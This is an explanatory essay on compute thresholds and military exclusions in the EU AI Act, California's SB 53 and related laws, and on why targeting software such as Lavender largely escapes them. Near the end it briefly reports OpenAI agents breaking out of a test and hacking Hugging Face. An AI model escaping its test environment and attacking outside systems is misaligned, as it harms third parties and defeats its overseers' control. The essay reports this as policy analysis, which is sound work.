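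## Compute thresholds and military exclusions in AI laws

Export law applies when software or know-how passes to a foreign buyer. AI laws also apply to developers and users at home, so they could cover a targeting program that an army builds or buys in its own country. Most such programs still fall outside these laws, because the strictest duties apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computation, and several laws exempt military uses of models of any size.

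### Thresholds and the duties they trigger

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the best-known early threshold. Companies training a general model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the US government and share the results of their safety tests. The order lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because even a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but American states kept the figure of 10^26.

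California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Under its definitions, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or begun to train one is a frontier developer, and it counts as "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The National Law Review explains that large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says the aim is to produce evidence about AI risks for later laws, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

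New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

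The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Its strictest rules on models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026, a model is in this class if technical tests show "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides it is equivalent. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

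Developers have fewer duties elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and none outside the EU required a developer to evaluate its model.

### Estimating a model's training compute

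A developer can estimate training compute before buying a single chip:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are small pieces of its data, such as parts of words. To process a token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. This estimate of about six operations per parameter per token suits transformers, the type of neural network behind language models and many image models. It is too low for convolutional networks, which use each parameter at many points in an image.

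A model that recognises military vehicles in aerial photographs could have one billion parameters and be trained on one trillion tokens, which is a generous amount. At 4,096 tokens per photograph, that is about 244 million photographs, counting repeats. Training the model would take 6 × 10^9 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^21, operations.

| Threshold | Operations | How many times the example model's compute |
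|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, biological models | 10^23 | About 17 |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | About 1,700 |
| California, New York, and the 2023 US order for general models | 10^26 | About 16,700 |

At 40% of their top speed, 64 Nvidia H200 chips would train the example model in under three days, but they would need about 12 years to reach the EU threshold and 125 years to reach California's. A laptop could train a hypothetical one-million-parameter version of Lavender, a program that scores people, in four hours. That training would take about 1.4 × 10^15 operations, and California's threshold is about 70 billion times higher.

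Lowering the thresholds wouldn't bring either program under these laws, because both laws also require generality. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The EU definition requires a model that "displays significant generality". A network that only marks tanks in photographs would meet neither definition, even if its developer trained it with 10^30 operations.

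Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047. He argued that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the exclusion of smaller foundation models among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

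A legislature could set a separate compute threshold for models trained mainly on surveillance data or aerial images, as the 2023 order did for biological models. But the threshold would have to be very low to cover the tank detector in the example, and it would then also cover models that count trees or map floods. Those models differ from a tank detector in their purpose, which can't be determined from the amount of computation.

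### Frontier models below 10^26

Lawmakers meant the thresholds to cover the most capable general models, but the American thresholds may no longer do so reliably. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan co-wrote the 2020 paper that popularized the six-operations estimate.

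California counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so it matters whether Anthropic's figures include it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification on social media that they do, and quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less". A reply points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

Models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year, mainly because training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much of the improvement comes from better software by comparing models' capabilities with the computation used to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months. If the gain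 is only threefold, closer to older estimates, the same reduction would take about 25 months.

Kaplan's statement shows that a leading developer can stay at the frontier with most of its models below the threshold. Some lawyers expected the opposite. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that more models could cross the threshold as computing advanced and investment continued, which would bring more developers under the law. That may still happen, because companies are also spending more on training, and Kaplan's statement covers only one company.

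Anthropic would still need a published framework, because "most" implies that some of its models did cross the threshold, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But developers must publish a transparency report only for new frontier models, so Anthropic could release a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations without a report. That model's training compute would be five times the EU threshold.

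Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. That weakens a common argument for thresholds, that outsiders can check them.

Daley pointed out that reasoning models can also gain capabilities without more training compute. Caputo (2025) anticipated this in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* and warned that AI laws around the world assumed more advanced models would come from larger training runs.

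California and the EU can both update their thresholds, but the EU can do it faster. The Commission can change the figure on its own, through a delegated act, to reflect better algorithms or hardware. In California, the Assembly's amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. The department accepted public comments for its first report until June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure.

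### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best-known defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk and would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Compute suits this purpose because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, whereas capability tests can't be run until a model exists. A threshold also spares small companies the cost of proving that their models are harmless.

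The EU's rules fit this defence fairly well. Crossing the 10^25 threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it. Under a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. California does not examine models above or below its threshold more closely. The threshold alone determines whether a general model counts as a frontier model, so a mistake in setting it matters more than in the EU.

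The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited scope but says the law's value depends on whether the state keeps updating the definition of "frontier". Both points seem right for the risks the law addresses, but neither helps much with targeting software, because a definition designed to identify unusually powerful general models is unlikely to cover a small tank detector.

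Capability tests are the most obvious alternative to compute thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, so that testers can measure how much the model helps. A test for targeting software would have to measure something else, such as how often the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one in dust, at night or from an unfamiliar angle. Armies could run such tests without a frontier laboratory, but no AI law requires them to. A government also can't rely on a capability test to find software it doesn't know exists.

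OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. Unlike training compute, loss reflects better algorithms, but it leaves out whatever the model learns through reinforcement learning. It also wouldn't help regulate a program that analyses photographs or phone records instead of text.

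Laws can also base duties on the developer's size. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which spares start-ups and universities, but this test makes little sense for military AI. An intelligence unit that writes its own targeting program has no revenue, and a new defence company may have small sales though its one customer is very important. Even a large defence company has no duties under SB 53 if it has never trained a frontier model.

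Designation by a regulator is more flexible than a compute threshold. The Commission's criteria, as listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include a model's number of parameters, data, computation, and types of input and output. The Commission could therefore designate a model like the 5 × 10^25 Claude in the example if the threshold rose above it. But it can designate only general-purpose models, so it couldn't add Lavender, however much harm the program did.

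California may move away from thresholds. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing at every stage. Such standards could apply to a company that makes a small image-recognition model, but most AI laws don't cover what the Pentagon does with it.

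### Three military exclusions

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to both armies and private contractors. The Act also does not cover a system that runs outside the EU if people in the EU use its output only for those purposes. An army could therefore rent a targeting service from abroad without bringing it under the Act.

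The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely. Governments also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law. Israel and the United States both signed in September 2024, but the convention doesn't regulate Israel's use of Lavender or the US military's use of Maven.

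SB 53 has no general military exclusion, but the state Assembly added an exemption for "lawful activity of the federal government" to the definition of catastrophic risk, the harm that most of the law's duties are meant to prevent. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. So a developer that sells to the Pentagon still has to publish a framework, but the framework need not address the dangers of lawful military operations.

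Under the EU exclusion, a military purpose exempts an AI system from rules that would otherwise apply, so an army has a reason to describe its AI as military. The purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite effect, because a military purpose turns an ordinary toxic chemical into a banned weapon.

### Why governments wanted them

The legal reason for these exclusions is that the lawmakers had limited authority over defence. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work, and its AI convention largely inherited that exclusion. Under the US Constitution, a state such as California can't regulate the federal government's operations, so SB 53's exemption gives up little authority that the state had.

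That explains California's and the Council of Europe's wording better than the EU's. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. National governments widened the exclusion to cover defence and national security during the negotiations. EU law probably didn't require them to go that far, at least for companies. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that governments couldn't exempt telecoms companies' handling of personal data from EU law simply by citing national security. Article 2(3) avoids a similar argument by covering every "type of entity".

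The EU has also set limits on military AI that it funds. Under a 2021 regulation, the European Defence Fund can't finance lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over attacks on people. This condition is again about autonomous weapons and doesn't mention software that recommends targets.

Governments also had practical reasons for the exclusion. The Act requires developers to document how high-risk systems work and to register many of them in a database, and an enemy could learn a lot about a targeting program from such records. Civilian safety rules also aim to stop products from injuring people, a standard that doesn't suit weapons. According to the Act's preamble, public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

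The concern about secrecy is real, but a military inspector with a security clearance could review classified programs, so a complete exclusion isn't necessary. The argument about international law is more important, but international law has few rules for the targeting software that EU governments were leaving to it.

### What armies are exempt from

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are an example of binding rules on decision support. They cover uses such as police work, border control and hiring. Developers must test these systems for accuracy, check that their data is suitable and build in automatic record-keeping. The people who oversee a system must be able to disregard its output, and the Act explicitly requires developers to help them stay aware of automation bias.

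The rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, is even stricter. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can waive this for police and border guards. These requirements, which have not yet taken effect, are close to the testing standards, records and checks that the law on attacks lacks. The Act will require nothing of a soldier who relies on similar software to choose a target.

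The comparison has limits. Nobody has shown that these rules work, and the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Requiring two separate confirmations would also be impractical under fire, though not in a headquarters, where selecting targets is more like a police analyst's work than a gunner's.

### Systems with civilian and military uses

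Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems only where they are sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes has to comply with the Act, but the armed forces can still use it for military purposes outside the Act. A military system that is later used for civilian purposes, even temporarily, also has to comply.

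| System | What the Act covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target-listing program sold only to armies | Nothing | The program and its use |
| Image-analysis program sold to border guards and an army | The product and its use by border guards | The army's use |
| Crop-mapping program that an army uses to find tanks | The civilian product, with few duties | The army's use, even if it modifies the program |
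| Military tracking program later lent to the police | Use by the police, who must make sure it complies | Earlier military use |
| General-purpose model used in a headquarters | The developer's duties for the model | The headquarters' use |

The Act helps most with the image-analysis program. Its developer has to test the product and document its data for the border guards, and the army may receive the same product. But the Act requires testing only for the civilian use. A program that reliably spots people crossing a border might still be bad at telling a fighter with a rifle from a farmer with a spade.

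A company can also avoid this overlap by selling two versions of its product. If it removes the civilian functions from one and sells it only to armed forces, that version falls outside the Act even though most of the code is the same. The phrase "in so far as" seems to allow this. A small company might still prefer a single compliant product because maintaining two versions costs money.

The crop-mapping example is closer to how armies increasingly obtain software. The program probably isn't a high-risk system, so its developer has few duties to begin with. When an army connects it to drone footage, the program starts doing something much more dangerous than its developer planned, and the exclusion begins to apply.

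### A covered model used for targeting

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^25 operations and sells it across the EU, and a European army uses it to rank possible targets. The developer still has all its duties for models with systemic risk. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could carefully evaluate all four without testing the model for targeting errors, such as mistaking a school for a barracks.

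The army will probably have a contractor adapt the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold, that is over 3 × 10^24 operations, or more than 500 times what the example tank detector took. Teaching a language model to rank targets would normally take far less, so the contractor would have no duties for the adapted model. If the contractor sells the resulting system only to armed forces, the Act doesn't cover the system either.

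Article 2(3) refers to AI "systems", whereas the threshold applies to "models", and the Act distinguishes the two. On a literal reading, the exclusion wouldn't cover a general-purpose model built only for an army. A company might therefore have to notify the AI Office about a very large military model it had sold to a defence ministry. Governments would object, and they could cite the separate sentence that protects their powers over national security. The question matters little while armies adapt commercial models, but it could matter if an army commissioned its own.

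The California law would probably not reach a mistaken strike either. Suppose a covered model is used in targeting, as Claude reportedly was in Maven, and helps put a school on a target list. An American officer approves the target, and more than 100 children die. SB 53's term "catastrophic risk" covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to the National Law Review. The strike would meet the threshold for deaths, but it must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or committing, "with no meaningful human oversight", what would be murder if a human did it.

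The exemption for federal activity applies if the strike was lawful, but not if it was a war crime. In the case of a war crime, the officer's approval still counts as human oversight unless a court finds that it wasn't meaningful. Requiring oversight to be meaningful improves on the UN characterization, under which any intervention may be enough. A lawyer could argue that 20 seconds of checking isn't meaningful oversight, but would still have to show that the model's own conduct amounted to something like murder, which is hard when the model only ranked a list.

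A recent civilian case shows how narrow SB 53's reporting duties can be. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California decided that the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If an incident that OpenAI investigated in public can fall below the threshold, an error inside a classified targeting system is even less likely to be reported to the state.

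The developer may not know about such an error. These laws don't require an army that runs a model on a classified network to tell the developer which targets the model suggested or what happened to the people at those targets. A contract could require the army to report serious errors in confidence, and the developer could then correct the model for its other military customers. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms for the Pentagon mention such a requirement.
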